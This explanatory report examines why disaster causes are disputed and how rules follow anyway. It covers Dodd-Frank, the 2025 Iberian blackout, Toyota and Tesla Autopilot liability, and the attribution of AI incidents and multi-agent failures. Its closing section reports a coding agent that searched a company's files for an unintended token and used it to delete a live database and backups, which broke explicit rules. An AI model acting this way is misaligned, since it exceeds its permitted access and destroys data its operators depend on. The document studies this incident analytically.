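The US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, in July 2010. The commission Congress had set up to investigate the causes didn't report until January 2011, and its ten members published three different accounts. The six chosen by Democrats blamed weak regulation, reckless management and excessive borrowing. Three of the four chosen by Republicans listed ten causes, starting with a credit bubble that had also affected Europe. The fourth, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy for encouraging risky mortgages.

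Much of the act did not depend on a particular cause. It required the largest banks to undergo stress tests and write plans for their own orderly failure, and both measures are useful whatever causes a bank's losses. Other parts addressed specific causes. For example, the act required mortgage lenders to check whether borrowers could repay.

Banks and other lenders bore most of the direct cost of the Dodd-Frank Act and lobbied hard against it. Nearly every Republican in Congress also opposed it. It passed because Democrats had large majorities and three Republican senators joined them, which gave it exactly the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. With those votes, its supporters could ignore rival accounts of the financial crisis.

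The disagreement over the cause may have affected what Congress left out of the act. Wallison's account supported shrinking Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies the government had rescued. Senators rejected a Republican amendment to wind them down, and the act only ordered a study. But the housing market depended on the two companies, so Congress had good reason to postpone that decision even if everyone had agreed with Wallison.

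In 2018 Congress raised the threshold at which banks automatically face the act's stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. Some Democrats voted for the change. Its supporters mainly argued that the rules cost mid-sized banks too much, an argument that didn't require a new explanation of the 2008 crisis.

### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. In June the Spanish government said that the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled too few power stations to control the voltage that day, and that some stations had failed to do their part. Red Eléctrica and the power stations' owners blamed each other. *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (The Citizen, 2026) reports that critics of the government blamed its reliance on renewable energy and its plan to close nuclear plants, an explanation that the government and some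 experts rejected.

The main parties to the dispute agreed that the voltage had risen too high. Power stations disconnect to avoid damage when this happens. But many stations also hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection can push the voltage higher and make the next station disconnect. Generators supplying about 2,000 megawatts shut down in three steps within 20 seconds. The grid's automatic defences cut off some customers, but that couldn't stop a blackout caused by excess voltage.

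An expert panel published its final report in March 2026. Its 49 members came from grid operators and regulators across Europe, and experts from two unaffected operators led it, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by the European association of grid operators. The panel found no single root cause, and its findings gave every party something to quote:

- **Red Eléctrica** switched some voltage-control equipment by hand, and about 42% of its capacity was not connected a minute before the blackout.
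- **Conventional power stations** did not always adjust the voltage as required, although they faced no financial penalty for failing to.
- **Renewable plants** mostly absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose.
- **Spain's rules** allowed a normal maximum of 435 kilovolts on the main grid, against 420 in Portugal, which left little room before generators disconnected.

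The panel said it was not allocating liability, according to the slides in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). It recommended changes to address each factor, all possible with existing technology.

Spain had made some changes by then, though not through parliament. In June 2025 the government issued an emergency decree to strengthen the grid, which would lapse unless the lower house approved it within 30 days. Much of the renewable energy industry wanted the decree, but in July the house rejected it by 183 votes to 165. The conservative People's Party, the far-right Vox and the left-wing Podemos all voted against it, and Podemos argued that it favoured the large power companies. These parties explained the blackout differently, but they could defeat the decree together because the government had no majority.

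Meanwhile, Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, changed the grid's operating rules in June 2025 so that renewable plants could actively adjust the voltage, an idea it had tested before the blackout. In October it approved further temporary changes after Red Eléctrica warned of new voltage swings. A month later, the cabinet put many of the rejected measures into an ordinary royal decree, which doesn't need a vote in parliament.

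The voltage rules met no comparable opposition, although they cost generators money to adapt their plants and consumers have paid through their bills for Red Eléctrica to keep more gas-fired stations running. The parties had all identified the same fault and were arguing over who was to blame for it. Better voltage control helps regardless of which company failed in April 2025.

### Cost, opponents and parties

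Each of these rules came before the main official account of the cause.

| Measure | Months from disaster to rule | Months from disaster to main report | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute aircraft tracking | 20 | 53 | Airlines |
| Florida's building law | 11 | 60 (technical findings only) | Owners of flats |
| Dodd-Frank Act | 22 | 28 | Banks and other lenders |
| Spain's first voltage rules | 2 | 11 | Generators and consumers |

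Cost explains more of what happened to these rules than doubt about the causes does. It explains the failure of Florida's first bill, the slow progress of aircraft tracking and both rollbacks. But the amount matters less than who has to pay it. Congress imposed costs on the banks, while Florida's senators tried to spare pensioners, who had far less money to spend on lobbying. About two million Floridians lived in apartment blocks more than 30 years old, and most politicians are more reluctant to anger that many voters than to anger bankers.

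The effect of organised opposition is hard to separate from that of cost, because people mostly organise against rules they expect to pay for. Reforms can also fail without such opposition. No powerful industry defeated Florida's first bill, and some of the companies most affected by the Spanish decree supported it.

Party division can stop a rule or produce one, depending on who has the votes. Spain's government lost because it lacked the kind of majority that let the Democrats pass Dodd-Frank. The chemical rule that followed the explosion in West, Texas, is even better evidence that the party in power matters. One administration finished the rule despite the arson finding, and the next cited that finding to delay it.

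Fading public attention explains the rollbacks better than it explains the original failures. Owners in Florida noticed the cost of the 2022 law every month, while other voters stopped thinking about Surfside. But fading attention can't explain why Florida's bill failed in March 2022 and passed in May, two months further from the collapse. Technical bodies also depend less on public attention, as ICAO was still working on distress tracking more than a decade after MH370.

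### When the disaster uses up the money

A severe disaster can make reform less affordable just as people start to want it more. *Focusing attention, defocusing policy* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026), a working paper from the London School of Economics, models this mathematically for climate policy. In the model, a disaster makes voters overestimate the chance of another, so they value prevention more. But it also destroys a share of the country's output and creates a need for rebuilding, so each unit spent on prevention means a larger sacrifice.

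For example, suppose voters think there is a 10% chance of a flood that would cost 100 units, and a prevention programme would halve that chance. The programme is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 units to them, so they support it at a cost of 4. After a flood, they put the chance at 20%, and the programme is worth 10. But if rebuilding is now so urgent that each unit of money is worth three times as much to them, the 4 units the programme costs are worth 12, so they reject it even though they think a flood is twice as likely as before.

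In Galanis and colleagues' model, worse disasters don't necessarily produce more reform, because in the most severe cases the shortage of resources can grow faster than the value of further prevention.

Galanis and colleagues' evidence is much weaker than their theory. Eight major storms hit western Europe in 1990. That year, Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had exceptionally many climate-related disasters by their own historical standards. Over the next decade, these four countries passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other western European countries did. Galanis and colleagues say this comparison illustrates their model but does not test it. Neither group had passed any such laws in the 1980s, so there was no earlier trend to compare. Counting laws also gives a carbon tax the same weight as a minor subsidy.

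One study of 85 countries found that more frequent or severe hazards were generally not associated with better policies for reducing disaster risk. People rarely dispute that water did the damage in a flood, though they may argue about who should have prepared for it. Reform therefore often fails to follow even when the immediate cause is obvious.

Budget strain probably explains little about reform after the air crashes and explosions discussed earlier, because they didn't noticeably reduce national output. It could matter more after a pandemic. Dodd-Frank passed during a period of very high unemployment, but most of its costs fell on banks rather than the public budget.

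### Do expensive fixes attract disputes?

A company may just fix a problem if the fix is cheap, but a costly redesign gives it good reason to hire experts and contest the cause. Disputes and failed reforms would then often occur together because expensive fixes lead to both.

Suppose 100 disasters have expensive fixes and 100 have cheap ones. Companies dispute the cause in 80 of the expensive cases and 20 of the cheap ones. Reform fails in 70% of the expensive cases and 20% of the cheap ones, and these rates are the same whether or not anyone disputes the cause.

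| | Cause disputed | Cause not disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive fixes | 56 of 80 fail | 14 of 20 fail |
| Cheap fixes | 4 of 20 fail | 16 of 80 fail |
| All | 60 of 100 fail | 30 of 100 fail |

Reform fails twice as often after a dispute, even though the disputes have no effect on it. A reader who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that disputes cause reform to fail.

This can't be the whole explanation, because some disputes don't start with the cost of a fix. People had rival theories about MH370 because nobody could find the aircraft. Florida's savings requirement was very expensive, but the senators who objected to it talked about pensioners instead of questioning whether poor maintenance had caused the collapse.

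Cost and doubt can also combine to defeat a rule. Suppose legislators weigh a rule's expected benefit against its cost, as in the earlier voting example, and the rule is worth 10 units if it addresses the real cause and nothing otherwise. They will accept a cost of up to 9 units if they are 90% sure of the cause, but only up to 5 if a dispute reduces their confidence to 50%. The dispute therefore defeats only rules that cost between 5 and 9 units. It would not reduce support for a measure that works equally well whatever the cause.

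On this view, the dispute can be a symptom and still help defeat reform. A company may dispute the cause of a disaster only to avoid the cost of a new rule, and still persuade the legislators whose votes decide whether the rule passes.

### Famous failures are a bad sample

Writers on failed reform tend to choose disasters with bitter, memorable disputes, which makes disputes look more harmful to reform than they are. In a hypothetical set of 800 disasters, half have a disputed cause, and reform fails half the time whether or not the cause is disputed. People remember 100 of the 200 cases in which a dispute preceded a failure, because these make good stories, but only 20 of the 200 cases in each of the other three combinations of dispute and outcome. Among the cases they remember, reform failed in 83% of the disputed ones (100 of 120) and 50% of the undisputed ones (20 of 40).

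MH370, Surfside, Dodd-Frank and the Iberian blackout have the opposite bias, since their use here depends on rules having followed without agreement on the cause. They show that reform doesn't have to wait for that agreement, but not how often a dispute prevents reform.

A fair test would start with a complete list of disasters, such as every fatal airline crash over several decades, and record what investigators recommended before looking at what regulators did. It would also need some cases in which doubt about the cause arose for reasons unrelated to the cost of reform. The loss of a flight recorder comes close, because whether a recorder survives a crash and is recovered depends largely on luck.

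Simply comparing crashes with and without recovered recorders would still be misleading. Recorders are more likely to go missing in remote places, where a crash may also attract less attention. Engineers need recorder data to design a repair, so losing it can delay a fix even if nobody disputes the cause.

A researcher could account for the difference in attention by comparing cause-specific fixes with cause-independent ones. Suppose cause-specific fixes take an average of three years when the recorder survives and five when it doesn't, while cause-independent fixes take two years when it survives and two and a half when it doesn't. Lower attention should slow both kinds, so she could attribute half a year of the two-year delay in cause-specific fixes to attention and the remaining year and a half to doubt about the cause. She would then have to read the case files to find out how much of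 that year and a half people spent disputing the cause and how much engineers spent looking for it.

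## Who is at fault when a driver and an automated car share control?

The driver and the carmaker can both be at fault for the same crash. If a driver stops watching the road and the carmaker's system allows it, the crash might not have happened if either failure had been avoided. In the United States, shared fault has probably slowed binding rules on driver assistance and left much of the argument to juries. Carmakers have still changed their cars, mostly through recalls or by choice.

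### Toyota's runaway cars

In August 2009 an off-duty policeman and three relatives died near San Diego when their Lexus, made by Toyota, would not slow down. A floor mat had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats, and millions over pedals that could stick. In 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the public about both problems.

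But some drivers described sudden acceleration that neither fault seemed to explain. Critics suspected the electronic throttle, which Toyota had introduced on the 2002 Camry to replace the mechanical link between pedal and engine with sensors and software. Others suspected that drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake, which can feel like brake failure.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, asked NASA to investigate. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)* (2011) reports that engineers searched more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. They also took six cars bought from owners who had complained and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference. They found nothing that would open the throttle wide by itself.

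The engineers did identify two ways the throttle might open by itself without leaving an error code. Two precise electrical faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a pressed pedal. The engineers found something like the first of these faults in a real pedal, where a tiny whisker of tin had partly shorted two signals. Alternatively, the main processor could malfunction and open the throttle while still controlling fuel and ignition normally.

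NASA judged electronics an unlikely cause of the large throttle openings that Toyota drivers reported, but warned that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system". The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful, declaring that "the verdict is in" and ruling out electronics as the reason the cars had sped out of control, according to IEEE Spectrum.

Toyota's testing could not rule out an electronic fault as a cause of unintended acceleration. According to NASA's figures, drivers reported about one case for every 1.4 billion miles driven, and Toyota had tested its systems over 35 million miles. Even if every report described a real electronic fault, that much testing would have had only about a 2.5% chance of producing one.

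### What the Bookout jury heard

In September 2007, Jean Bookout, 76, was leaving an Oklahoma motorway in a 2005 Camry when the car sped down the ramp and crashed. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota denied that the car was defective.

At the trial in October 2013, the software expert Michael Barr testified for the plaintiffs that a software malfunction had caused the crash and that Bookout had not pressed the wrong pedal, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013). The Camry's software ran 24 tasks, all meant to run continuously. Barr's team showed that changing a single bit of memory could stop one of them, and that the throttle could then stay open without any safeguard activating. In a statement reproduced in Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he said his team had found the malfunction that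 NASA had looked for.

Barr's work is good evidence that the software could fail in this way, but much weaker evidence that it did in Bookout's car. According to NASA, the recorder in that year's Camry stored nothing from before a crash. Safety Research & Strategies reports in *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout* that Bookout had pulled the parking brake and left a 100-foot skid mark. This shows that she was trying to stop, but a driver pressing the wrong pedal would also be trying to stop.

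Claims Journal (2013) reported that a lawyer for Bookout told the jury that complaints of sudden acceleration had risen by 400% after Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. NASA had found no consistent rise in complaints across Toyota's models when they got the new throttle, but found that complaints rose with publicity.

The jury blamed the electronics and awarded $3 million in compensation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013), it also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for others, which exposed the company to punitive damages. Toyota settled within hours, so no higher court reviewed the finding.

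### Two rules that regulators dropped

When the NASA study came out, the U.S. Department of Transportation said NHTSA was considering a rule on brake override, which cuts engine power when the brake and the accelerator are both down. Brake override helps whether a floor mat or a sticky pedal is holding the accelerator down. It doesn't help a driver who presses only the accelerator by mistake, and it might also fail if the software is at fault.

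NHTSA proposed requiring brake override in April 2012 and withdrew the proposal in May 2019. By then every new light vehicle had the feature, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems* (2019), and nearly all manufacturers had fitted it to their 2012 models. Without a rule, carmakers remain free to decide how well it works. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Auto safety regulator scraps its proposal to prevent unintended acceleration* (2019) feared this would lead to crashes that minimum standards could have prevented.

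Doubt about the cause hurt the other half of the proposal more, which would have updated the rule that a throttle must return to idle when the driver releases the pedal or a part disconnects. NHTSA had no evidence that disconnected parts were a serious danger in electronic systems, and it didn't know which failures were. It also objected that throttle software had become hard to regulate separately from the rest of the car and that engines idled too variably for the proposed test. NHTSA had abandoned an earlier version in 2004, before the Toyota dispute, so the dispute can't be the whole explanation.

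In December 2012 NHTSA also proposed making event data recorders compulsory. These store data such as speed, braking and throttle position from the last seconds before a crash. NHTSA dropped this proposal too, because 99.6% of new light vehicles from model year 2017 already had a recorder, according to its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Event Data Recorders* (2019). Most of the public comments had been about privacy. Jason Levine, the head of the Center for Auto Safety, objected that investigators would need uniform data more as safety technology advanced (Reuters' *U.S. will not seek to require event data recorders in cars, trucks*).

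### How Autopilot divides the driving

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. The driver must watch the road and take over immediately if the system makes a mistake. Such a system is called driver assistance because the driver remains legally responsible for the car.

Suppose Autopilot misses one hazard in 1,000, and the driver is looking away 10% of the time. If these are independent, the car hits one hazard in 10,000. Tesla could halve the crashes by halving the number of hazards the system misses, and the driver could halve them by looking away half as often. Each can therefore truthfully say that the other could have prevented half the crashes.

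How well the system works affects how closely drivers watch it. If Tesla improves Autopilot so that it misses only one hazard in 2,000, but drivers trust it more and look away 20% of the time, the car still hits one hazard in 10,000. A carmaker can foresee this and design the car to check the driver's attention or keep the system off where it works badly. The design can therefore be a cause of a crash even if the driver was breaking the law.

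US agencies disagreed early on about Autopilot's role in crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry in Florida, and the Tesla driver died. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. That September, the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the lorry driver for not giving way and the Tesla driver for not paying attention, but added that Autopilot's design had contributed. It recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention better.

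### Benavides v. Tesla

Nineteen months after those recommendations, on 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he reached down for his phone. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old who was out stargazing, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

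Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault because he was speeding, reaching for his phone and pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot, according to Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*. Blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so Tesla couldn't accuse them of misusing its product.

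The plaintiffs criticised the name "Autopilot". They also said Tesla let drivers use the system on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention (Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025)). In 2017, the NTSB had asked carmakers to fix both design problems.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, Michigan Public (2025) reported, bringing the total Tesla owed to $243 million.

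The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash. Tesla repeatedly denied having the data until the plaintiffs' forensic expert recovered it. Tesla then said it had made a mistake and hadn't thought the data was there (Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot*). Even if that is true, the case shows how much an injured person can depend on the manufacturer for evidence.

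Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). After the verdict, Tesla asked the court to overturn it, but Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The limit would cut Tesla's total to about $170 million. The court appears not to have ruled yet. A Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems died in committee in March 2026.

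Tesla has settled several other cases since the verdict. In September 2026 it reached a confidential settlement over a 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine, killing the driver. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed claims based on Elon Musk's public statements to go ahead (凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026)).

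### The recall and later investigations

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but agreed in December 2023 to recall about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. It sent them a software update with more warnings for inattentive drivers.

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, closed in April 2024, identified 467 relevant crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. In many of the crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to react. NHTSA treated this as evidence that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, since Tesla could have foreseen the misuse. Tesla could cite the same finding as proof that the drivers were to blame.

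That month NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued after the update. In October 2025 it opened another investigation, into Teslas that ran red lights or broke other traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that drivers must also supervise.

A more recent crash resembles both the Benavides case and the Toyota dispute. A Model 3 hit a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. That finding points to the driver, but it doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal.

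### Whom people blame when both make mistakes

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between a driver and an automated car. In five studies, people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian, then rated the human and the machine from 0 to 100. In most versions, one of the two was driving and the other was supposed to step in if needed.

When only the driver or only the car made a mistake, people mostly blamed the one that made it. For example, they blamed a car that wrongly overrode a careful driver. When both made mistakes, people blamed the driver more. The first three studies also asked who had caused the death, and their figures combine the ratings of blame and cause.

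| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human when both erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between hitting one person and five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic news article | 2.6 |

The study that best represents the American public found a difference of only 2.6 points. The difference was statistically significant, but too small to be much help in predicting how a jury would divide fault.

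In the second study, people gave a fully automated car an average of 75.6 points, but only 59.5 if a human was supposed to be supervising it, even though the car failed to avoid the pedestrian in both cases. A company can therefore escape some blame by making a human responsible for catching its system's mistakes, even if few people could do so reliably.

Later research partly supports these findings. In 2022 Beckers and colleagues found that people mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car even when they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash. The same year, Liu and Du found that people judged a crash more harshly if the automation had caused it than if the human had. Awad and Levine, by contrast, found no reliable difference between human and machine in crashes with only one mistake.

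Awad and Levine's team expected juries to be too lenient with carmakers when both the driver and the car had made mistakes, and suggested that federal rules might be needed instead. The Benavides jury assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, but it was hardly lenient with the company. Jurors hear detailed evidence about the design and what the company knew, while participants in the experiments read a short scenario.

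### What crash reports can settle

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance or automated driving was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Without that window, a crash might go unreported if the system switched itself off a second before impact. NHTSA relaxed some of the reporting requirements in 2025.

The reports help NHTSA notice patterns, such as repeated collisions with fire engines, but they don't establish that the system caused a crash. They are also a poor way to compare carmakers, because a company whose cars automatically send it data will learn about more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints.

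A rule from December 2024 requires any event data recorder fitted to a new car to store 20 seconds of data before a crash, with ten measurements a second, instead of five seconds with two a second. At the speed of McGee's Tesla, that extends the record from about 140 metres of road to about 550. The rule was due to take effect in September 2027, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases it in between 2028 and 2031, which should save the industry $36 million to $90 million. Carmakers said they needed time to add memory and backup power. Safety campaigners replied that the changes were minor and that the delay would take full compliance more than a decade past Congress's deadline.

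A group from the engineering association IEEE also opposed the delay and asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for recorders that distinguish human from machine driving. Such a recorder would be useful when a driver and a carmaker disagree about who was in control, but it would have settled little in the Benavides case because McGee admitted what he had done. The jury had to decide whether Tesla should have designed Autopilot to account for drivers like him.

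### Did the argument move to the courts?

Shared fault probably slowed American rules on driver assistance. More than six years passed between the NTSB's recommendations and the Autopilot recall, and throughout, Tesla could reply that its drivers had agreed to pay attention. The recall applied only to Tesla, and NHTSA does not appear to have set a general standard for monitoring drivers' attention.

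But American regulators have also been reluctant to make rules for cases where no driver shares the blame. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme to evaluate cars with fully automated driving systems, and later withdrew that too. The regulators' general preference for voluntary measures may therefore explain much of the delay.

The courts have partly filled the gap, but slowly: the Benavides verdict came more than six years after the crash. It required Tesla to pay damages but not to change its cars, and the public learns little from confidential settlements about what went wrong. The $200 million in punitive damages was also small for a company of Tesla's size. It was about 0.02% of Tesla's value at the time, based on estimates of about a trillion dollars cited by the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025).

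Even so, the verdict gives carmakers a reason to design for inattentive drivers. Other companies worry that juries will hold them liable even when a driver is reckless, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla warned that the verdict would "chill innovation" and harm road safety. Tesla could be right if carmakers responded by removing features that prevent crashes. But they can also limit where a system works and check that the driver is watching. General Motors had done both with its Super Cruise system since 2017, two years before the crash in Key Largo.

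## Why is it hard to say whether the model, the deployer or the user caused an AI incident?

It is hard to say who caused an AI incident because several parties could usually have prevented it, and the evidence showing whose failure mattered most is often missing or private. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts it into a product or workflow, and the user operates it. Drivers and carmakers already share fault for crashes similarly. AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, often involve more companies and may behave differently when someone repeats the same task.

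### An agent that deleted a company's data

On 24 April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing.

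The agent ran into a problem with its login credentials and searched the company's files for another way in. It found a token, a kind of digital key, for PocketOS's account with the cloud provider Railway. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also let anyone who had it delete stored data. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that contained both the live database and its recent backups.

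| Point | Who controlled it | What could have prevented the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic | A model that reliably stops and asks when its credentials fail |
| System instructions | Cursor and PocketOS | Rules that the agent followed more reliably |
| Permissions | PocketOS and Railway | A token that could only manage web addresses |
| User's request | PocketOS | An instruction to stop if the task required new credentials |
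| Approval | Cursor and Railway | A person confirming the deletion |
| Backups | PocketOS and Railway | A recent copy stored somewhere else |

Under the but-for test, anything without which the loss wouldn't have happened counts as a cause, so each company can point to a cause that another controlled. Anthropic could say that nobody should leave a key to live data where a test agent can find it. PocketOS could say it didn't know what the key could do, and Railway could say it had carried out a valid command. The roles also overlap. PocketOS was Cursor's user, but it acted as a deployer when it gave the agent access to its files.

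PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed Cursor, Railway and "an industry that markets AI safety faster than it ships it" in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He had an interest in blaming his suppliers, but Railway's response partly supports his complaint. Railway recovered the data and extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statement when that article was published.

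### Why the evidence often runs out

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. Suppose an agent would delete the database in one of every 200 attempts at a task. An investigator who repeats the task 100 times has a 61% chance (0.995<sup>100</sup>) of never seeing a deletion. She would need about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one. To have a good chance of finding out whether clearer instructions would have halved the risk, she would need roughly 9,000 attempts with each set of instructions.

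The system may also change before an investigator can test it. Developers update their models, and deployers rewrite instructions and fix weak points. Railway changed its deletion policy within days, so anyone who repeated the PocketOS task there now would be testing a different system.

A log of the original run would be better evidence, but it may not have been kept, and whoever holds it often has a stake in what it shows. Even a complete log records only what happened, not what the agent would have done with a narrower token or a different model.

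An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what caused an incident. When asked to explain itself, the PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Crane called this a confession, but the model wrote it after the event and could have produced a plausible explanation from the record, much as an outsider could. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution for this reason.

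Experimental evidence suggests that a model's answers can leave out information the model contains. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked small models to find the mistake in records of other agents' failures. They also trained a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to find the mistake from a model's internal activity. For one model, the probe picked the right step in 47.6% of the shorter records, while the model's written answers were right in at most 14.3%. The models were judging other agents' mistakes, so this is only indirect evidence about how models explain their own.

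### Which agent failed, and when?

The cause is even harder to identify when several agents share a task. One may plan, another search the web and a third write code, and the planner's mistake may become visible only in the code. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a benchmark that tests whether AI can trace such failures. It contains 184 failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours marking the agent and step responsible for each failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements.

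The benchmark defines the cause of a failed run with a version of the but-for test. To test an agent's mistake, the experts imagine replacing it with the correct action and letting the later steps follow from that. The mistake is "decisive" if the run would then have succeeded. If several mistakes are decisive, only the earliest counts as the cause.

Blaming the earliest mistake gives every failure a single cause, but it is only a convention. An investigator who followed it would blame the coach crash on whichever of the brake design, the skipped inspection and the driver's choice of gear came first, even though each was necessary for the crash.

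In 2025 Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the decisive mistake in a record of AI agents' work: showing it the whole record at once, showing it one step at a time, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contained the mistake. The best method for naming the agent that made the mistake was right 53.5% of the time. A different method was best at finding the exact step, and it was right 14.2% of the time. On long records from a hand-built system, no method found the exact step more than 8.8% of the time. Always blaming the last step would have been right in 12.1% of those records, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

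Results have improved greatly since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method called EMFA, and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method of the same name. Both methods first map how information passed between steps and then look for the mistake that spread. Zheng and colleagues also tested recent commercial models with a simple prompt.

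| Method | Source | Records tested | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMFA with GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | Hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Zheng and colleagues | Hand-built system | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | Hand-built system | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Zheng and colleagues | Automatically built systems | 65.1% | 52.4% |
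| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Deng and colleagues | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Even DeFA missed the exact step in almost half of the 184 records. Small differences in the table mean little. Judging by their percentages, the two Claude models seem to have been tested on only 28 records, so one extra correct answer adds 3.6 points.

DeFA did much better on a sample from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where it found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 text records. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each record in this benchmark comes from a successful run that failed after an error was inserted. The cause of each failure is therefore known for certain, but an inserted error may be unusually easy to spot.

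In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that the wording of a single step is sometimes enough to identify the error. For one of the systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier that read each step separately found the error in all 311 records, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%. On another benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones. DeFA may not have relied on such clues, since models without special training mostly ignored the one Xu and Gao tested. But its score of 80.3% is still a poor guide to how well it would do on real accidents.

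Knowing which agent failed can also be of limited use. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a method using GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the hand-built system's records but found the faulty step in only 6.9%, so the system's developer would often have known which agent to repair without knowing what to change.

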